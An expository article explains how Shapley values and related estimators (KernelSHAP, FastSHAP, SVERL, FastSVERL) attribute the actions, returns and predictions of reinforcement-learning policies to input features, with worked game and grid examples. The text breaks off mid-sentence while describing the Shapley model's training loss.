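# Shapley values, TreeSHAP and XRAI as explanations of neural and tree-based policies

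## Policies, attributions and the Shapley value

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and reward, the policy is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why the agent acted as it did. Shapley values, TreeSHAP and XRAI explain a single output of a policy or any other predictive model by dividing that output among the inputs. Shapley values apply to any function. TreeSHAP computes them exactly and quickly for decision trees, and XRAI ranks the regions of an image.

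At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. In the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the state has four features: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The actions are a push to the left and a push to the right, and the agent earns a reward for every moment the pole stays up. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define a policy as a map from each state to probabilities over the available actions. The return from time $t$ is the sum of all later rewards,

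$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much distant rewards count. Training aims at a policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average of this sum over everything that chance might do.

A neural policy passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and the last layer gives a score for each action. A tree policy consists of threshold tests on state features that lead to actions, as Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SPOT*. For example, a test may check whether the pole leans right by more than a certain angle. The result determines which branch to follow, and the path ends in an action, such as a push. One kind of policy can imitate the other. For example, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts from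 a trained neural policy, records many of its state-action pairs and turns them into a tree.

A person can follow a small tree by hand, so Xiong and colleagues prefer learning small trees directly to explaining neural policies afterwards with tools such as SHAP, whose output they consider potentially incomplete or misleading. This is good advice when a small tree performs well enough. But a tree ten levels deep can have 1,024 leaves, and many practical models sum the outputs of hundreds of trees, so using trees doesn't by itself remove the need for attributions.

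### What an attribution asks

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the user asks which features mattered and by how much. The answer is a list of signed numbers, one per feature, for one output at one input.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, open with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. A simple statistical classifier put her chance of survival at 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Her sex raised the estimate, her third-class ticket lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. These three contributions account for the difference between the two figures, so calculating them requires a reference value such as the 32%.

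Changing the reference input can change the attributions. Suppose a model multiplies two features, and both equal 1, so the output is 1. With a reference of (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets half the credit. With a reference of (1, 0), the first feature already equals its reference value, so the second gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey, who use this example, regard both attributions as valid because they explain different comparisons.

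Measuring a feature's share by hiding it alone and seeing how far the output moves misses every case in which another feature can stand in for it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so both values receive zero, although together they determine the result. Redundant inputs are common in practice (a position and a speed measured over time carry much of the same information). To catch these cases, one has to look at what happens when several features are hidden together.

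### The Shapley formula

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley had solved the corresponding problem for people in 1953. A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a characteristic function $v$, which assigns a number to every subset of them. The subsets are the coalitions, and $v(S)$ is what the members of $S$ achieve together. To explain a policy, one takes the features as players and lets $v(S)$ be the output, say the probability of a push to the right, when the features in $S$ are known and the rest unknown. (Some authors call $v$ the value function, a name that in reinforcement learning already belongs to the expected return.)

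A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in $v$ when that player joins. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is a weighted average of these changes over all coalitions that lack player $i$:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The weights look arbitrary until one imagines the players arriving one by one in random order. With $P_i(O)$ for the set of players who come before $i$ in the ordering $O$, the same quantity is

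$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \bigl[v(P_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(O))\bigr],$$

a plain average over all $n!$ orderings. A particular coalition $S$ turns up as the set of earlier arrivals in exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them, because its members can arrive in any order before $i$ and everybody else in any order after. Grouping the orderings by who came first therefore gives back the weights of the subset form.

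Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. Let $v$ be 1 if a coalition can pass the motion and 0 if it can't. No party can pass it alone, but any two can, since even A and C together have 51 votes. So in every order of arrival, the second party to arrive raises $v$ from 0 to 1, and the other two add nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

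The subset form gives the same value. For party C, the four relevant coalitions are the empty one, A alone, B alone, and A with B, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. C changes the outcome only when it joins A alone or B alone, so its Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

Two seats thus count for as much as forty-nine, because the game measures the power to change an outcome, and seats matter only through the majority rule. If two seats move from B to A, so that the parties hold 51, 47 and 2, the values become 1, 0 and 0. A feature of a policy can behave in the same way. A small difference in a sensor reading can matter a great deal if it determines which side of a threshold the state falls on.

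### Why these numbers and no others

Plenty of other formulas would also divide an output among features. What distinguishes Shapley's is that no other rule meets four requirements at once.

- Completeness: the attributions sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the output with everything known minus the output with nothing known. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions. For an agent that flips a weighted coin at each step to choose between two policies, a feature's attribution is the same weighted average of its attributions under each.
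- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same attribution.
- Nullity: a feature that changes the output of no coalition gets zero.

Shapley's formula meets all four. Completeness is easiest to see from the ordering form. Within a single ordering, the marginal contributions are the successive changes in value from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$, so they sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, and averaging over orderings preserves this total.

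Nullity, symmetry, completeness and linearity together allow only one set of attributions for each game. To show this, we first subtract $v(\emptyset)$ from every coalition's score, which leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. We then consider a simple game in which a coalition scores 1 if it contains all of a chosen non-empty coalition $T$, and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ never change the score, so by nullity they get zero. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by completeness the shares sum to 1. Each member of $T$ therefore gets $1/|T|$. After the subtraction, every game is a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way. We find the weights by working up from the smallest coalitions, giving each coalition the part of its score that the smaller coalitions inside it haven't already supplied. Linearity then fixes the attributions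 for the whole game. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) gives the full proof.

In the parliament, each single party has weight 0 and each of the three pairs has weight 1. The pairs' weights add up to 3, but the full parliament's score is 1, so the coalition of all three parties has weight −2. Party A receives half the weight of each of the two pairs it belongs to and a third of the −2. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3, as before.

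None of the four requirements follows from the others. Giving every player zero violates only completeness. Using one fixed order of arrival instead of the average violates only symmetry. Splitting the total equally among the players who make some difference somewhere violates only linearity. Splitting it equally among all players violates only nullity, as Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) point out in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*. The same is true of every fixed blend of the equal split and the Shapley value, except the pure Shapley value itself, so without nullity there would be infinitely many candidates. Casajus and Huettner (2013) show in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* that if nullity is replaced by a requirement to give zero to players whose presence reduces any coalition's score to zero, the equal split is the only rule that satisfies all four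 requirements.

Shapley's original list has three axioms, the first of which includes both completeness and nullity. As Sobolev reproduces it in *Shapley value*, this axiom requires any coalition that contains all the influential players to divide the full total among its members. Some textbooks also list three axioms, which can give the impression that nullity doesn't have to be assumed.

Nullity is open to dispute as a rule for dividing wealth among people. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues observe that, taken at face value, it would justify excluding the unemployed from any share of national income. This objection does not apply to features, because they have no needs. An equal split would credit a disconnected sensor with as much of an action as a working one, making the fault harder for an engineer to find.

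### From voting games to SHAP

Shapley developed the value as part of his doctoral work at Princeton. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he later described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", which is the ordering formula in words. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied it to voting models, one of its first uses, in a 1954 paper reprinted in Roth's collection *The Shapley Value*.

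Machine learning took up the idea much later. In 2009 Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a colleague explained a classifier's predictions by retraining it on every subset of the features and comparing the results. In a 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead kept the original classifier and averaged its output over all values that the ignored features might take, treating those values as equally likely. They proved that the resulting contributions are Shapley values, and they estimated them by sampling instead of running through every subset. The method gives a sensible answer for "1 OR 1". The average output is 3/4 when neither value is known and 1 when either or both are known, so each feature gets 1/8, half of the difference.

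*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended this method to cover a wider range of explanation techniques, and a year later came the paper that made it standard. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that six existing methods all explain an output by the same kind of sum,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i,$$

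where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The six included LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's behaviour with its behaviour on a reference input. Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties. Local accuracy is completeness under another name. Missingness gives zero to a feature that is absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays level in every coalition, its attribution must not fall. Only the Shapley values have all three, so any method of this form that computes something else must violate local accuracy or consistency. They named their version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, and released software under the same name.

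The theorem proves that there is one right way to divide the output for a given characteristic function, but as Sarpong and Commey stress, it leaves the choice of that function open. Two analysts who choose different functions can therefore get different exact Shapley values for the same policy in the same state.

### Missing inputs and too many coalitions

That freedom exists because a policy has no defined output when inputs are missing. In the parliament, the rules defined $v$ by counting votes. A policy for the pole takes four numbers and returns an action, but its output for three numbers is undefined. If the first test in a tree concerns the angle of the pole and the angle is unknown, neither branch is the correct one. Entering zero doesn't help, because zero is a real reading that means the pole is upright. Most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, so Lundberg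 and Lee replaced the undefined output with the average output given the known features. There are other ways to fill the gap, and the choice among them can determine whether a feature that the policy never uses gets any credit.

The other difficulty is the number of coalitions. With $n$ features, the formula uses all $2^n$ of them. Four features give 16 coalitions. Twenty give 1,048,576, which is about the point beyond which Sarpong and Commey consider exact evaluation generally infeasible. For a small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, the count has more than two thousand digits, too many for faster computers to make enumeration feasible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists the exact problem as NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

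Drawing orderings at random gives an estimate that is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many draws. Each draw can also require a lot of computation, since a single $v(S)$ may itself be an average over thousands of ways to fill in the missing features. TreeSHAP avoids enumerating every coalition by using the branching structure of trees, and XRAI avoids coalitions of pixels by scoring whole regions of the image.

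## A vehicle that follows road signs: explaining actions, returns and predictions

One has to choose which number to divide among the inputs before filling in the missing ones. The Titanic classifier had only one such number, the predicted chance of survival. An agent has several, because its policy gives a probability for each action, the actions earn a return, and many agents also predict that return. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that earlier uses of Shapley values on agents were incorrect or incomplete because they overlooked these differences. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), gives each quantity its own characteristic function. They extended it in the 2025 paper that contains the parliament example.

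The 2025 paper's running example is an autonomous vehicle crossing a city. At each junction, a road sign shows the only two features, the direction and the distance to the destination. At the first junction the arrow points right and the distance is 10 miles, so the state is (R, 10). The vehicle turns right, reaches a second junction with the state (L, 2), turns left and arrives. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, with no discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination by an equally long route. Turning right at the second would have taken the vehicle off the map and ended the trip without the reward for arriving.

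One can ask why the vehicle turned right at the first junction, how much seeing the sign there helped it do well, or how much the sign helps predict the return. Beechey and colleagues call the answers explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions, respectively.

### Three characteristic functions

Let $x$ be the current state, $x_S$ the values of the features in a coalition $S$, and $\pi(a\mid x)$ the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in $x$. For behaviour, the characteristic function is

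$$v_{\text{act}}(S)=\sum_{x'} p^{\pi}(x'\mid x_S)\,\pi(a\mid x').$$

The weight $p^{\pi}(x'\mid x_S)$ is the share of time that an agent following the policy spends in state $x'$, counting only the moments when the features in $S$ have the values $x_S$. The sum is therefore the average probability of $a$ over the visited states that match the known features. This average equals the policy's actual probability of $a$ in $x$ when every feature is known, because only $x$ matches, and the overall frequency of $a$ when none is known.

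Averaging is a reasonable stand-in for a policy with missing inputs because no other rule that uses only the features in $S$ comes closer to the original policy in mean squared error. Beechey and colleagues considered two alternatives. One is to train a new policy on each subset of the features, but this would solve a different problem, and the new policy might not resemble the original agent, particularly if that agent played badly. The other is to feed the existing network a special value for "unknown", but the network was not trained to treat that value as missing information.

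For outcomes, the characteristic function is an expected return,

$$v_{\text{ret}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_S}\bigl[G_t\mid X_t=x\bigr],$$

where $X_t$ is the state at time $t$. The policy $\mu_S$ uses the averaged probabilities above whenever the agent is in $x$, and the original policy with all features everywhere else. Any change in the return therefore comes from what the agent couldn't see in that one state.

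For predictions, let $\hat V(x)$ be an estimate of the expected return from $x$, made by the agent or by an outside observer. Then

$$v_{\text{pred}}(S)=\sum_{x'} p^{\pi}(x'\mid x_S)\,\hat V(x').$$

This is the first formula with the estimate in place of the action probability. Some features are unknown to the forecaster, but the forecast is always about an agent that sees every feature.

### The values at the two junctions

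The vehicle passes each junction once per trip, so it spends half its time in each state. It turns right at one of the two junctions, so the probability of turning right is 0.5 when neither feature is known. In state (R, 10), knowing either feature raises this probability to 1, because a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles each occur only at the first junction. The first feature in an ordering therefore adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orderings gives each feature a Shapley value of ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25.

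The expected return in the same state is 8 for every coalition, so both attributions are 0. Even a vehicle that sees nothing and picks a turn at random reaches the destination in two turns.

If the estimates are accurate, the predicted return is 8.5 when neither feature is known, the average of 8 and 9. Knowing either feature is enough to place the vehicle at the first junction, which lowers the prediction to 8. Learning the other feature then changes nothing, so each feature's Shapley value is ½(−0.5 + 0) = −0.25.

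| State | Quantity | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Attribution of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R, 10) | Probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (R, 10) | Expected return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (R, 10) | Predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| (L, 2) | Probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (L, 2) | Expected return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
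| (L, 2) | Predicted return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

At the second junction, a vehicle without either feature turns left half the time and gets 9, and otherwise drives off the map and gets −1, for an average of 4. Either feature alone restores the full 9, so each has a Shapley value of ½(5 + 0) = 2.5.

The behaviour attributions are the same size at both junctions, and the return attributions differ because the actions have different consequences. Let $Q(x,a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in $x$ and following the policy from then on. If the agent can't come back to $x$ and every action is available there, $v_{\text{ret}}(S)$ is a weighted sum of the action probabilities, with the $Q(x,a)$ as weights. Linearity then gives

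$$\phi_i^{\text{ret}}=\sum_a Q(x,a)\,\phi_i^{a},$$

where $\phi_i^{a}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for the probability of action $a$. At (L, 2) each feature has 0.25 for turning left and −0.25 for turning right, so its return attribution is 9 × 0.25 + (−1) × (−0.25) = 2.5. At (R, 10) both turns are worth 8 and the terms cancel. In general, a feature can settle which action the agent takes and still have no effect on the return, provided that the actions it decides between are equally good.

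The distance gets half the credit even if the vehicle follows only the arrows, because each distance on this trip always appears with the same arrow. Beechey and colleagues also calculate the values for a vehicle that turns at random whenever it can't see the arrow. The direction then gets all the credit, 0.5 for the action at either junction and 5 for the return at the second. The choice between the two versions is part of a general dispute over whether to fill in unknown features conditionally or interventionally.

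Attributions for behaviour and predictions always average to zero over states when each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it, so the average can't show which features matter overall. For example, the direction's attribution for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Beechey and colleagues prove that this cancellation happens for every policy. For any coalition $S$, the average of $v_{\text{act}}(S)$ over the visited states is the overall frequency of the action, so adding a feature doesn't change the average. Return attributions don't have to average to zero, and here they average 1.25 per feature.

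### When information lowers the return

A return attribution can be negative even for an agent that plays perfectly when it sees all its features. Beechey and colleagues show this with a small grid where states 1 and 2 share a row, and states 2, 3 and 4 share a column. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal chance. The best move is east in state 1, which leads to state 2, and north in states 2, 3 and 4. Each move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal earns 10.

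In state 2, the return with full information is 7. An agent that knows neither coordinate goes north with probability 6/7, because that is the policy's action in six out of seven visited states, and its return is about 6.83. If it knows the column, it always goes north and gets 7. If it knows only the row, it could be in state 1 or state 2, so its probability of going north falls to 2/3 and its return to 6.5. The attributions are 1/3 for the column and −1/6 for the row. Hiding the row makes no difference once the agent knows the column, so a negative value doesn't mean that the agent would do better without the feature.

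### Why a value function explains only a forecast

A value function predicts the expected return from each state. Its Shapley values measure how much each feature contributes to that prediction, not how much the feature affects the agent's performance. Beechey and colleagues showed in 2023 that using these values to explain performance can overstate or understate a feature's effect.

In their Tic-Tac-Toe example, the agent and its opponent both play perfectly, so every game is a draw. The agent gets −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In the position they examine, it has to mark the bottom-centre square immediately or lose. The value function is 0 for this position and every other position the agent can reach, so $v_{\text{pred}}(S)$ is 0 for every coalition and all nine squares get an attribution of 0. Someone who read these attributions as an explanation of the agent's performance would wrongly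 conclude that it could ignore the board.

The return attributions are highest for the opponent's two marks, which show the threat. An agent that can't see them averages its move probabilities over other positions that look the same to it, then rescales them over the legal moves. As a result, it sometimes misses the block and loses. With full information the return is 0, and with none it is minus the probability of missing the block. The nine attributions therefore add up to the probability that an agent that sees none of the board would lose.

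The opposite error appears in a grid two squares wide where the best move is north in every state. The agent needs two moves from the bottom row, for a return of 8, and one from the middle row, for a return of 9. In a bottom-row state, the vertical coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the value function, because learning that coordinate lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. But the agent would go north even without knowing the coordinate, so the coordinate's attribution for the actual return is 0.

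The vertical coordinate gets an attribution of zero even though it determines how far away the goal is, and so physically affects the return. *BXRL* (2026) points out that these attributions measure only how useful a feature is as information for decisions, so a feature deeply involved in the dynamics can get zero. It proposes dividing up a measure of a chosen behaviour instead of the return.

Expected return also doesn't measure risk. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, point out that a gamble and an action certain to succeed can have the same expected return. They therefore compute Shapley values for the variance of the return, and split that variance into a part due to features the agent can't see and a part due to chance in the environment. In one Tic-Tac-Toe position, against an opponent that moved at random, the opponent's weak edge move contributed most to reducing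 the part due to chance.

### Earlier applications

According to Beechey and colleagues, applied papers often did not make clear whether they were explaining behaviour, outcomes or predictions, and none explained outcomes. Two papers on emergency control of power systems and one on traffic lights applied the SHAP software to a value function, so their attributions explain predictions.

In *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021) used deep Q-learning, in which a network predicts a return for every action, and presented the SHAP results as an explanation of the agent's policy. This description is partly justified. A Q-learning agent normally takes the action with the highest predicted return, so the difference between a feature's attributions for two actions shows how much that feature contributes to the gap between their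 predicted returns. The attribution for a single action doesn't show this, because a long queue of cars might lower the predicted return of every signal setting by the same amount and have no influence on the choice.

A larger group of papers applied SHAP to the policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) did so for an agent that controls a car's speed. Such attributions describe the agent's behaviour and mislead only if a reader takes them as a measure of its performance. When the actions are discrete, however, SHAP has to average action numbers, which can produce nonsense. If 0 stands for left, 1 for straight on and 2 for right, an agent that goes left and right equally often has an average action of 1, which means straight on.

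Dividing action probabilities among the features avoids this problem. *Reinforcement learning with explainability for traffic signal control* did this in 2019 for an agent running a roundabout with 11 signal phases. Beechey and colleagues accept this as an explanation of behaviour, but object that the paper doesn't specify which distribution of states the averages cover. They also note that all these papers treat the features as independent, because SHAP does.

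### Continuous actions

A robot arm or a steering wheel doesn't choose from a short list of actions. Its action is a real number, such as a torque, and the probability of any exact torque is zero, so there is no action probability to divide. Many policies of this kind draw the action from a bell curve whose width is fixed and whose mean $m(x)$ depends on the state. SVERL then divides up the mean:

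$$v_{\text{mean}}(S)=\sum_{x'} p^{\pi}(x'\mid x_S)\,m(x').$$

The attributions are in the units of the action. If the policy applies 3 units of torque in some state and 1 unit on average, the features' attributions sum to the difference, 2.

This works best when nearby actions have similar effects. Suppose a vehicle swerves left around some obstacles and right around others. If the obstacle's position is unknown, the mean action is to drive straight on, which the policy never does. The fixed width is also a restriction, because a policy can change how much its actions vary, and a feature that affected only that variation would get no credit. Beechey and colleagues give no worked example for continuous actions because they would have to estimate how often the policy visits each region of a continuous state space. They leave that to later work.

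Others had already applied SHAP to such policies without this estimate. Remman and Lekkas (2021), in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, trained a robot arm in simulation to move a lever, transferred the policy to a real arm and explained its actions using data from the real episodes. They questioned their own results because SHAP assumes independent features, but some parts of the arm's state are correlated. A follow-up, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021), compared SHAP's general-purpose estimator with a version that accounts for causal relations between features, at moments when the arm was pushing, grasping or pulling the lever.

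### Mastermind and Minesweeper

Beechey and colleagues tried all three explanations on a reduced version of Mastermind, in which the agent has three guesses to find a secret code. The code is AA, AB, BA or BB, and each wrong guess gives a reward of −1. After each guess, one clue gives the number of letters in the right place and another gives the number of correct letters in the wrong place. The board has 16 features.

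In the reported episode, the code is AB and the agent first guesses AA. Every guess is equally good on the empty board, so no feature gets credit for the return, although the empty bottom row gets credit for the choice of AA. The clue then shows that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets large positive attributions for the agent's next guess and for its return, and a large negative attribution for the predicted return. It helps the agent play well, but the expected return is lower than it would have been after a clue of 0. A clue of 0 would have left only BB, for an expected return of 0. With two codes left, the agent has an even chance of another wrong guess, so its expected return is −0.5.

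The Minesweeper board has 4 by 4 squares, two hidden mines and about 175,000 possible states. The 16 features are the squares, each either unopened or showing the number of adjacent mines. In one position, several clues reveal where the first mine is, but only the clue at square (4, 2) fixes the location of the second. That square gets by far the largest attribution for the return. The clues about the first mine are interchangeable, so each contributes only in coalitions that lack the others.

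In the same position, the two unopened squares that hide mines have negative attributions for the return. Beechey and colleagues guessed that this was because seeing that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They checked the behaviour attributions, which confirmed this for both squares. One move earlier, the first mine's attribution for the return was not negative. Knowing that its square was unopened still made the agent more likely to open it, but raised the probability of the best move, on a different square, by much more. Beechey and colleagues could not have told which explanation was right from the return attributions alone.

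A mistake in the 2023 paper shows how easily a wrong explanation can seem convincing. In an example where a taxi collects a passenger on a grid, the paper reported that the taxi's vertical coordinate mattered more for the return than its horizontal one. It attributed this to the penalty for trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place, which an agent that sees only its horizontal position is more likely to incur. In 2025, the authors reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. Their explanation had relied on only a few of the coalitions.

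Minesweeper is near the limit for exact calculation. According to *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025), the number of terms needed for one explanation is the number of coalitions times the number of states. For this board, that is 65,536 × 175,000, or about 11 billion. *ReShap* (2026) accordingly lists SVERL as a method for low-dimensional discrete states and small action sets. Larger agents need approximations.

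## A code-breaking agent with too many features for exact values

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to calculate as Mastermind gets larger. Beechey and Şimşek label each version with three digits, which give the code length, the number of guesses and the alphabet size. Each guess takes up one feature for each letter in it, plus two for its clues. Mastermind-222 has 8 features and 53 states. Mastermind-463 has 36 features, at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states and 81 possible actions. Its features form about 69 billion coalitions, far more than the million or so that are practical to enumerate.

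An estimate of the Shapley values has to shorten both the sum over coalitions and the average over states that defines each $v(S)$. The general methods below mainly shorten the sum.

### Sampling orderings

The simplest estimate averages the marginal contributions over $m$ random orderings instead of all $n!$. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that a single ordering gives a marginal contribution for every feature. Starting from $v(\emptyset)$, adding the features one at a time and recording each change takes $n+1$ evaluations of $v$. Completeness holds within every ordering, so even a very poor estimate satisfies it.

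The typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, worked out how many orderings are enough. If a feature's marginal contributions lie within a range of width $r$, its estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the exact value with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$m \ge \frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

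A marginal contribution to an action probability lies between −1 and 1, so its range is $r=2$. In the worst case, keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 95% probability then requires 73,778 orderings, or about 2.7 million evaluations for 36 features. If the standard deviation of the contributions is at most 0.05, another of their bounds lowers this to 500 orderings.

A common improvement is to follow each ordering with its reverse, so that a feature that came early also comes late. For the vehicle's two features, one such pair gives the exact values. In the parliament, however, reversing A, B, C doesn't help, because both orderings give all the credit to B. Mitchell and colleagues also tried choosing each new ordering to differ from the earlier ones. Under certain conditions, the error of one such method shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. Choosing the orderings takes computing time, but usually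 much less than evaluating the model.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator of Lundberg and Lee, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for attributions whose sum over each coalition comes as close as possible to that coalition's output:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

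The weight would be infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the method fits those two exactly. The attributions must therefore sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. With four features, coalitions of one or three features have weight 1/4 and coalitions of two have weight 1/8. LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, so it doesn't generally produce Shapley values.

The parliament example shows why the regression works. All six coalitions in the sum have weight 1/3. A single party scores 0, so its error is the size of its attribution. A pair scores 1, and because the three attributions must sum to 1, its error is the attribution of the party left out. The regression therefore minimises $\tfrac{2}{3}(\phi_A^2+\phi_B^2+\phi_C^2)$ with the total fixed at 1, which gives each party an attribution of one third.

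For larger problems, KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random in proportion to their weights and solves the regression for that sample. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) showed that the result approaches the exact values as the sample grows, but could not prove that it is right on average. In 250 runs on one prediction from census data, the bias was negligible, so almost all the error was random. The variance fell in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is now the number of coalitions, so the typical error again fell as $1/\sqrt{m}$. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but on four data sets it needed 24 to 1,269 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

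Covert and Lee made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average by sampling each coalition together with its complement (the features it leaves out). They also added a stopping rule, which the original method lacked. For example, sampling can stop when the largest standard deviation among the estimates is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions.

More samples don't remove every error. Sarpong and Commey note that, by default, KernelSHAP fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones. In the vehicle example, it would give the policy a right arrow with 2 miles to go, a sign that never occurs on the route. The estimate therefore converges to the Shapley values of a different characteristic function from the one in SVERL.

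### FastSHAP

Both methods repeat their whole computation for every new input. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a neural network that takes an input and outputs all its attributions at once. The training minimises KernelSHAP's squared error, averaged over many inputs and random coalitions. It needs only the outputs for those coalitions, not precomputed Shapley values.

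The network's attributions $\hat\phi_i$ need not have the right total. Jethani and colleagues share the gap equally among the features:

$$\phi_i \approx \hat\phi_i+\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\Bigr).$$

In the parliament, the regression without its constraint gives each party 0.4, for a total of 1.2. Subtracting a third of the excess from each party leaves the exact value, 1/3. Splitting the excess equally is correct in every game because the weights are symmetric across features, so the constraint moves every attribution by the same amount. Even if the network is imperfect, this correction can't increase its overall squared error. It moves the estimate to the nearest set of attributions with the correct total, and the exact values also have that total.

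The remaining error depends on the network's size, its training data and how well it was trained, so spending more time on a single explanation doesn't reduce it. On news, census and bankruptcy data, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Sampling feature orderings took 300 to 1,000, and adding each ordering's reverse cut this to 200 to 500. Lundberg and Lee had found that KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than sampling, but the sampling method they compared it with estimates each feature separately.

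Training FastSHAP saves time only when many explanations are needed. On small photographs divided into 196 patches, it took about 12 hours to train and then explained 1,000 images in a few seconds. KernelSHAP took about seven and a half hours to explain the same 1,000 images, so FastSHAP is faster overall after about 1,500 images.

### FastSVERL

This approach suits agents, which may pass through thousands of states in an hour. Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL adapts FastSHAP to agents using two networks, a characteristic model that estimates $v(S)$ and a Shapley model that estimates the attributions.

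To explain behaviour, the characteristic model receives a state in which a value that never occurs naturally replaces every unknown feature. Its target is the probability that the policy gives to an action when it sees the whole state. Training minimises

$$L(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,a,S}\bigl[\pi(a\mid x)-\hat v_{\beta}(x_S,a)\bigr]^2,$$

where $x$ is a state that the agent visits, $a$ a random action, $S$ a random coalition and $\beta$ the network's parameters. This error can't reach zero, because states with different targets look the same once some features are missing. The best the network can do is to output the mean of those targets, which is the SVERL characteristic function.

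Predictions work the same way, with the predicted return as the target. Returns are harder to estimate because hiding features in one state changes what the agent does there and therefore what happens later. Estimating each return separately would require solving a new learning problem for every state and coalition pair. FastSVERL trains one network for all the pairs, either on new episodes in which the agent acts with some features hidden or on stored experience.

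The Shapley model outputs attributions $\hat\phi_i(x,a;\theta)$, with parameters $\theta$, and its training minimises

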